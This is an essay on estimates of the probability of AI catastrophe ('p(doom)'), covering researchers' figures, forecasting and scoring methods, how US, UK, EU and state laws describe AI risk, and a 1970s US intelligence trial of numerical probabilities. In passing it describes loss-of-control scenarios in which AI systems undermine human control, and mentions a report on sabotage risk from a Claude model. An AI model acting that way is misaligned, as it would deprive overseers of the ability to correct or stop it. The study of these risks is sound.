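# Why policymakers resist numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe

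## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and what they mean

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who build or study AI give these estimates in interviews, surveys and social media posts. Published estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99%, and several of the best known are between 10% and 25%. Most governments decline to use such estimates. Intelligence agencies, doctors, insurers and nuclear regulators have all had to decide what to do with similar numbers, and have reached different decisions.

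A p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that measures how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know.

### September 2026

For years, mostly AI researchers discussed p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic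 researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

Others also gave warnings, some with numbers and some without. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no percentage (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). On 16 September, Hinton spoke at a briefing for US senators (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026).

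Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Hinton's reply in an October interview with the Guardian. Hinton said that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

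### Who estimates what, and by when

The table lists some of the figures in circulation, each with its event and time span. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the statements behind Dario Amodei's and Yoshua Bengio's numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports those of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The two extremes come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and the researchers' survey comes from Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

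| Who | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | things go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none given |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% (given in 2023) | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given |
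| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | three years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% | "doom", undefined | none given |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none given |
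| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | none given |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 (median) | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | by 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| Four leading AI models, September 2026 (median) | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | nearly the same event | by 2030, 2050, 2100 |

These people were mostly answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. For this reason, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the estimates directly. It also marks which estimators build or fund AI systems.

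"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years on current trends. The study defined catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The kinds of risk overlap, so the researchers advise against adding the percentages up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, and its expert panel gave a median probability of 62% by 2050. An official who hears "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" cannot tell whether it refers to a very expensive accident or everyone's death.

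Time spans matter just as much. If the annual risk were constant, 10% over a decade would mean about 1% a year, 70% over three years about 33% a year, and 5% by 2100 less than 0.1% a year.

Different definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Anything that kills all humans within ten years also kills more than 10% of them before 2050. Someone who shares Hubinger's view must therefore give the latter a probability of at least 10%, which is at least five times the 2% given by the median expert on the Institute's panel.

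Retelling adds to the problem, because people tend to repeat the percentage but lose the event and the date. The Forecasting Research Institute presents Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but Amodei told Axios that things might go "really, really badly". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon. The same article reports that Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now ten years or less, a change that the percentage alone does not show.

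One advantage of surveys is that everyone gets the same wording. The largest published survey, *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked about extinction in several ways, and depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On the version in the table, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, gave some participants a version with a 100-year deadline, and their mean answer was 14.4%, the figure *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers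 in November 2026, so the standard figure for what AI researchers think is three years old in a field that changes quickly.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% in response to nearly the same question, but notes that this audience was self-selected. Kauk put the question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this apparent consensus probably reflects what people have written, including published surveys.

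Estimates also depend on assumptions about human behaviour. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, and the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Most public estimates don't state any such condition. A commenter under an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil compared the problem with asteroids. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, and then ask how much a deflection mission would change it. "If nobody does anything" has no clear meaning for AI, because AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable as they go. If a forecaster says 2% because governments will probably step in, that estimate is not a reason for governments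 to stay out.

### Frequency and degree of belief

People use "probability" in two senses. It can mean a frequency, the share of comparable occasions on which something happens. An insurer, for example, works out the yearly chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Probability can also mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

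A one-off event can have only the second kind of probability. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so there is no series of cases to count. Shendruk bases her case against p(doom) on this point. She argues that rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights, while p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and averaging many hunches produces one more hunch. Hinton and LeCun, whose estimates in the table differ by a factor of a thousand, would agree with much of this, since Axios reports that both have called such numbers wild guesses.

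Shendruk is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but that doesn't make every number equally good. A person's estimates have to be consistent, so extinction by 2050 cannot be likelier than extinction by 2100, and they should change with the evidence. Consistency alone isn't enough to choose between 10% and 1%, though, and that choice is most of the difficulty for an official who has to defend a figure in public.

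The usual remedy is to take a frequency from a reference class, a set of past events that the forecaster considers similar enough to the one in question. For a new bridge, the class might be other bridges of the same design. For advanced AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses. No new technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk close to zero, but many species that came up against a more capable competitor died out, which suggests a much higher one. Even if the frequencies are reliable, choosing the class is a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected candidate classes for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across the board) and knew of no earlier attempt to do so, largely because the technology is "in a real sense unprecedented".

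A 10% that comes from chance also differs from a 10% that comes from ignorance. A fair ten-sided die shows a seven one time in ten, and studying the die beforehand won't improve that estimate. But if someone who has heard only rumours about a sealed box gives a 10% chance that it holds a diamond, better information could move that figure to 1% or 90%. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge rather than randomness is called epistemic, and the uncertainty in p(doom) seems to be mostly of this kind. Inside an AI laboratory, Axios observes, 10% "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". People outside interpret it as they would the failure rate of an aircraft.

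### Scoring a forecast

Degrees of belief can be tested if the forecaster states enough of them. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still unhelpful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives people no way to tell which days are more likely to be wet.

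The Brier score covers both faults. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 90%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because of the squaring, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose nine out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90% each time averages (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09, while one who said 100% or 80% each time averages 0.10.

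This scoring method works poorly for forecasts of extinction within ten years. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. The second did better, but a single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, especially as the first also gave a 90% chance of survival. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds experts to account by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, a method Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" in this case.

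Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute are now trying a way around this problem. Their dashboard shows AI models' forecasts of AI-related harms, ranging from a thousand deaths or equivalent damage to the death of a tenth of humanity. The less severe harms may well become observable, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the more severe ones. The Institute also reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts, on its benchmark. A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions, but extending that trust to an unprecedented event relies on the untested assumption that the skill carries over.

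### Accuracy, usefulness, acceptance and legitimacy

Arguments about p(doom) tend to slide between four questions:

- Is the number accurate?
- Is it useful to someone with a decision to make?
- Do officials accept it, in the sense that they take it in and act on it?
- May it properly justify a rule that binds other people?

Whether a forecast is accurate, whether it is useful and whether to act are largely separate questions. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have failed the company, because the planners had not asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Hinton, by contrast, does not claim that his 10% is accurate but thinks it is useful as a warning. People can also act without a number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers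 agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

Observers can tell whether officials accept an estimate by watching what they do with it. Whether the estimate may justify a rule is a question of legitimacy, which here means acceptance that an estimate may properly be used in decisions that bind others. A ban on training large models would cost their developers a great deal of money and might deprive patients of a drug. Those people can fairly ask who produced the number, by what method, and how they could challenge it. Shendruk writes of experts' p(doom) figures, "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method". An official could find Hubinger's estimate entirely convincing in private and still see no way to present it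 to a court.

How reliable a probability estimate needs to be depends on how it is used. Some estimates are used only within an analysis. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million; anyone who doubts the 0.1% can substitute another figure and see how the result changes. An estimate given to a minister or a senator needs to be more reliable, because the listener usually gets the percentage without the workings and may mistake a rough guess for a measurement. Reliability matters most when the estimate is part of a rule, such as one that forbids a company to release a model when the risk exceeds a fixed level. The company then has a strong incentive to commission a lower estimate, and somebody needs the authority to decide which estimate counts.

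## How governments and AI laws state the risk today

Governments have published a good deal about AI catastrophe, but hardly any of it includes a probability. Some of the same documents do give probabilities for pandemics, asteroid strikes or the pace of AI progress. The US Congress has asked the Department of Homeland Security to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are, and the European Union asks the same of the companies that build the models.

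### Congress asks for a 30-year estimate

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act covers human extinction and events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also requires a forecast, "both qualitatively and quantitatively", of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. This is close to an official request for p(doom), except that it covers all causes together rather than AI alone. For individual threats, including those from emerging technologies, the Act requires a separate likelihood only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and an explanation of whatever makes the risk hard to assess.

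The department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards. Their summary describes the likelihoods like this:

| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid or comet about 3 km across | about once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | 0.0067% a year, or about once in 15,000 years |
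| Warming of more than 4°C | below 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | estimates vary from negligible to above 80% |
| Severe pandemic | no figure; human behaviour increases the likelihood |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues, whose study has a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", give two reasons for the missing AI figure. They say that the likelihood depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI, and that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to go on.

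The first reason seems weak, because nuclear war also depends on human decisions and the summary still reports a range for it. A range from negligible to above 80% doesn't help a planner much, but it shows how far experts disagree, and the summary could have reported the spread of p(doom) estimates in the same way. The second reason is better, because geologists can date old craters and eruptions and astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

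The gap had some effect on the planning options in the study. Under response and recovery, the authors list food stockpiles for nuclear war and evacuations for asteroids, but they write that the category does not apply to AI, given the uncertainty about how a catastrophe would unfold. Yet their options for making an AI catastrophe less likely include pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, which is about as drastic as any option for the other five hazards. They could therefore suggest a way to prevent the catastrophe without knowing its probability, but they suggested no way to respond once it had happened.

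They also recommend that governments develop plans for a risk once adequate evidence supports the assessment. Taken alone, that recommendation would have governments put AI last among the risks they plan for. They add that planners should adapt to uncertainties that no research will resolve, and ask for federally funded research to reduce the others.

Congress required a first report within a year of the Act and another every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. By then, seven years of Evan Hubinger's "next decade" will have passed.

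### Britain's likelihood bands

The British government does publish a figure for pandemics. Its National Risk Register is, as the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) explains, the external version of an assessment that the government makes for its own use. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and officials score them for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five bands of likelihood:

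- below 0.2%
- 0.2–1%
- 1–5%
- 5–25%
- above 25%

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is in the 5–25% band and has the highest impact score, "catastrophic".

The scores refer to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Officials consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats can change much more quickly. The register also has likelihood bands for terrorist attacks and for a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies. British officials therefore estimate likelihoods even for threats that depend on human decisions or change quickly.

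They have not done this for AI. The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. The category fits some effects of AI, such as a slow change in the job market, much better than it fits a sudden loss of control, which would look more like what the guide calls an acute risk, a "discrete, time bound" event that needs an emergency response.

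The Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not promise to add them. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood. When the new edition appeared in July, the guide still described AI as a chronic risk that can also worsen acute ones, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The government is clearly analysing the danger, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials have a probability for it in an unpublished document.

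Published p(doom) estimates would fit into the British bands. If the annual risk were constant, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would mean about 5% over five, which is at the bottom of the pandemic's band. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 0.3% by 2030 for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, which would be two bands lower. Both conversions are rough. Hubinger worries mainly about future systems, so less than half of the ten-year risk would fall in the first five years, and officials might exclude human extinction as a highly unlikely extreme. An official filling in the register would still only need to choose a band, but reputable estimates fall in different ones.

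### Scientists who leave out the number

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives no probability for loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park started this international report on the science of AI risk and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio had personally given a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023. Over 100 experts contribute to the report, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content, so cautious civil servants are not the only reason official reports lack numbers.

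They report that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible. In their account three conditions must hold:

- AI systems become capable of undermining human control.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

Experts disagree about all three conditions, and even small differences grow when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 12.5% for all three together (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues list "uncertainty estimation" and detailed threat modelling (working out step by step how a harm could come about) among the main gaps in the evidence. They tell policymakers to prepare for a risk whose likelihood,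 nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous".

The same report gives probabilities for other things. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, in the next few years, AI will advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report also says that experts gave even odds that models will reach a certain accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Bengio's foreword presents forecasts as an improvement on the first edition, meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

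The most likely explanation for the difference is that these forecasts can be proved wrong within a few years. Anyone can check a score on a mathematics test in 2027 or 2030 without first agreeing on what "doom" means. But the writers don't attach probabilities to every question of that kind. They include four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and the writers call all four plausible without ranking them.

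According to Bengio and colleagues, governments wanted the assessment so that institutions could respond to risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". But for loss of control, readers learn that the severity could be extreme and that the likelihood is disputed. In a foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, describes risk management for AI as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues write that engineers in established safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, and that AI developers cannot yet offer any robust assurance of that sort.

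### The EU asks the companies

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The definition, as quoted in an article by Emergo by UL, covers significant effects on the European market that result from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. It doesn't specify a death toll, sum of money or probability.

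Codes of practice under the EU AI Act must take account of both the severity and the probability of systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Independent experts, with Bengio again among the chairs, wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs describe the code as a voluntary way for companies to meet binding obligations.

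CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the procedure. A company first writes scenarios of how its model might cause harm, then analyses how they could unfold after release. It uses that work to design tests of the model. The company then uses the test results, along with monitoring after release, to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk. Finally, it compares these estimates with risk tiers it set in advance, which must be measurable.

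This is the clearest case of an official body asking for probabilities of serious AI harm. But the code lets companies express them in words such as "unlikely", so a company can comply without giving a percentage. Each estimate also covers only one company's model and one kind of risk. The estimates can't be added up to get the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the worst cases may involve several companies' systems at once.

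Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they estimate the danger of models they want to release. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Regulators can ask to see the developer's reasoning, but for many of these risks they have no independent figure to compare with its estimate.

### Deaths, dollars and computing power

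California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act define AI catastrophe by its size. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, does much the same.

| Text | Harm that counts | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | a "foreseeable and material risk" |
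| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | an "unreasonable risk" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | no percentage |

Both state laws also cover harm only if it comes about in certain ways, such as through help with a biological or chemical weapon, or through an AI system doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's.

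Neither state sets a probability. Their laws use the words "material" and "unreasonable" instead. Lawyers are used to such words, and courts settle their meaning case by case. A court can count deaths and dollars after an accident, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the chance beforehand had been 2% or 0.2%. The harms these laws cover are also far smaller than those in most p(doom) estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI disaster with roughly the death toll set in California's law was more likely than not by 2050, but gave only a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. A legislature that wanted to set a maximum probability would need a separate one for each size of disaster.

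The legislators did use exact numbers to define which companies the rules cover. California's main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An official can check both figures without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. However, computing power is only a stand-in for danger. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a threshold for training does not capture.

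SB 53 then leaves the hardest judgement to the developers, who must publish their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The leading companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework has "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has long worked in a similar way. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level, the company applies certain safeguards, an arrangement Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. Because a model either passes a test or fails it, the company can tell which safeguards apply without estimating the chance of catastrophe. Setting the level still involves an implicit estimate, since whoever chose it must have thought the risk below it acceptable,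 but the company does not have to state that estimate.

Companies that describe a model's overall risk tend to use words rather than numbers. In a 2025 report on the danger of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong at up to 25%. The two statements are compatible because the first is about one existing model and the second is about the whole future of AI. But a senator who reads the news will see the 25% figure rather than the wording that regulators find in the company's formal documents.

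### What officials say when asked

Officials seldom answer the p(doom) question directly. The best-known exception is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency. In 2023 she said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that her figure was about 15%, and described this as an optimist's answer. The number is in the middle of the range that AI researchers and company leaders give. Khan offered it as a personal opinion in an interview, and did not have to defend it as the basis for a rule.

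Ministers have been more careful in formal answers. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, replied to a question about what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described a "science-led approach" and accepted that AI might advance very fast, with far-reaching effects on society and national security. He acknowledged a serious possibility in writing, but this wording commits him to much less than a percentage would.

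Senator Bernie Sanders has given the strongest response in Washington to the September 2026 warnings. Axios reported that he proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would depend on a system's traits, so officials would not have to calculate how likely it was to cause a disaster. Members of Congress would still have to decide whether the danger justifies a ban, but they could vote for it while holding very different views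 of the odds.

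## American intelligence and the trial of percentages in 1976

In 1951 American intelligence officials discovered that they had approved the same wording despite holding very different views of the odds. Officials have argued ever since about whether to put numbers on their judgements, and in 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages.

### The Yugoslavia estimate

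National Intelligence Estimates are the American agencies' joint reports on questions that usually can't be answered with certainty. In March 1951, one of them called an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds.

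Kent then asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The board had misled its readers, and its own members had agreed only on the wording. This was the board's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones had the same fault. In a survey by David Wark, which the CIA published in 1964, only about half the respondents gave "serious possibility" a figure within ten points of the most common answer, compared with about 80% for "highly likely".

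Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to assign numbers to expressions of probability. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but decided the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept only five levels between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about | Implied range |
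|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | | |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | | |

The scale has no phrase for a probability between 12% and 20%. Kent also left out "possible". He wanted to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst had no basis for estimating, and he did not allow adjectives in front of it. RAND's entry for an AI catastrophe, "deeply uncertain", serves roughly the same purpose.

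### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who opposed the table "poets" and those on his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense of the odds. One of them told Kent that he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". They liked expressions such as "may well" because they could use them to hint at a likelihood when the evidence would not support even "probably". Kent considered this fudging, but he accepted their argument that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer states it, though he wrote that he was "not reconciled" to this and deplored it.

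Even the mathematicians, Kent among them, wanted estimates to use words rather than percentages. Kent wanted analysts to write "probable" and readers to know that it meant about 75%. He gave up hope of getting his table of these meanings into every estimate, and other offices used the same words in their own ways. Photo interpreters, for example, called something a "possible" missile site when they thought that explanation was more likely than any other, which Kent would have called "probable". A 2005 note in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* records that report writers at the National Security Agency had once used "possible" for about 20% and "probable" for about 80%.

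Kent's readers would not accept that some things were impossible to estimate, and asked what the analysts were paid for. The analysts once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They feared someone would separate the tables from the warnings in the text, so they printed another warning across the tables in red. Similarly, when people repeat P(doom) figures, they tend to leave out the event and date the figures refer to.

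### Who wanted percentages

By the 1970s the main pressure for numerical probabilities came from the people who read intelligence. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces this pressure through declassified memos. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who worked for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff, told the heads of the intelligence agencies that their ways of conveying uncertainty were "unsatisfactory". He enclosed a RAND paper on how to express uncertainty in numbers. Kissinger's talking points for a hearing in January 1974 included a complaint that the agencies failed to "give quantified probabilities whenever possible".

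The Pentagon pressed hardest for analysts to quantify uncertainty. Marchio's longer account of the period, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), describes a December 1973 letter in which an assistant secretary of defense asked for better figures on the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet missiles. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, agreed that the problem was real but doubted that anyone could solve it completely, and did not want a new committee for it. Robert Ellsworth, who became deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman kept asking. In May 1975 Cordesman sent a list of faults in intelligence reports, including that analysts often failed to quantify uncertainty or show a range. Ellsworth particularly disliked phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will".

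So senior officials were asking for probabilities, and many of the people who would have had to supply them were reluctant. The situation with AI today is roughly the reverse.

The DIA was more willing than most agencies to use percentages. Its director until late 1975, Daniel Graham, had worked under Kent and printed a version of Kent's table inside the covers of the agency's estimates. Samuel Wilson, who took over in May 1976, told Marchio that he and Graham both thought intelligence analysts could be more precise "if the weatherman could use numbers". The comparison is only partly fair, because a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an analyst may wait years to learn what a foreign government intended, or never learn it.

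### What the agency printed

The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, including some of its Defense Intelligence Notices, the agency added two things to the text:

- a percentage, such as 30%, 50% or 90%, for the probability that a judgement was right
- a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low

The letters supplied information that the percentages left out. A 70% based on good sources looks the same as a 70% based on a few rumours, although new information is much more likely to change the second. P(doom) figures also don't show how good the evidence behind them is.

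At the end of the trial the agency asked 750 readers of the notices what they thought, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgement, and added credibility to briefings that used the material. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. Overall, they thought such expressions most useful in reports on current events, less so in longer-range estimates and least of all in reference material.

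In July 1976 the agency therefore dropped the letters and began to give a percentage for every major judgement and projection in its notices. It also decided to try similar methods in some of its estimates and in selected reports on the strength and organisation of foreign forces. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that. The agency arranged courses to teach analysts how to assess and express uncertainty, and by early 1979 one of them had had 210 students, including 44 from the CIA. One of the CIA graduates found no support back at the office for applying the methods to political analysis.

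### A favourable survey and an indifferent one

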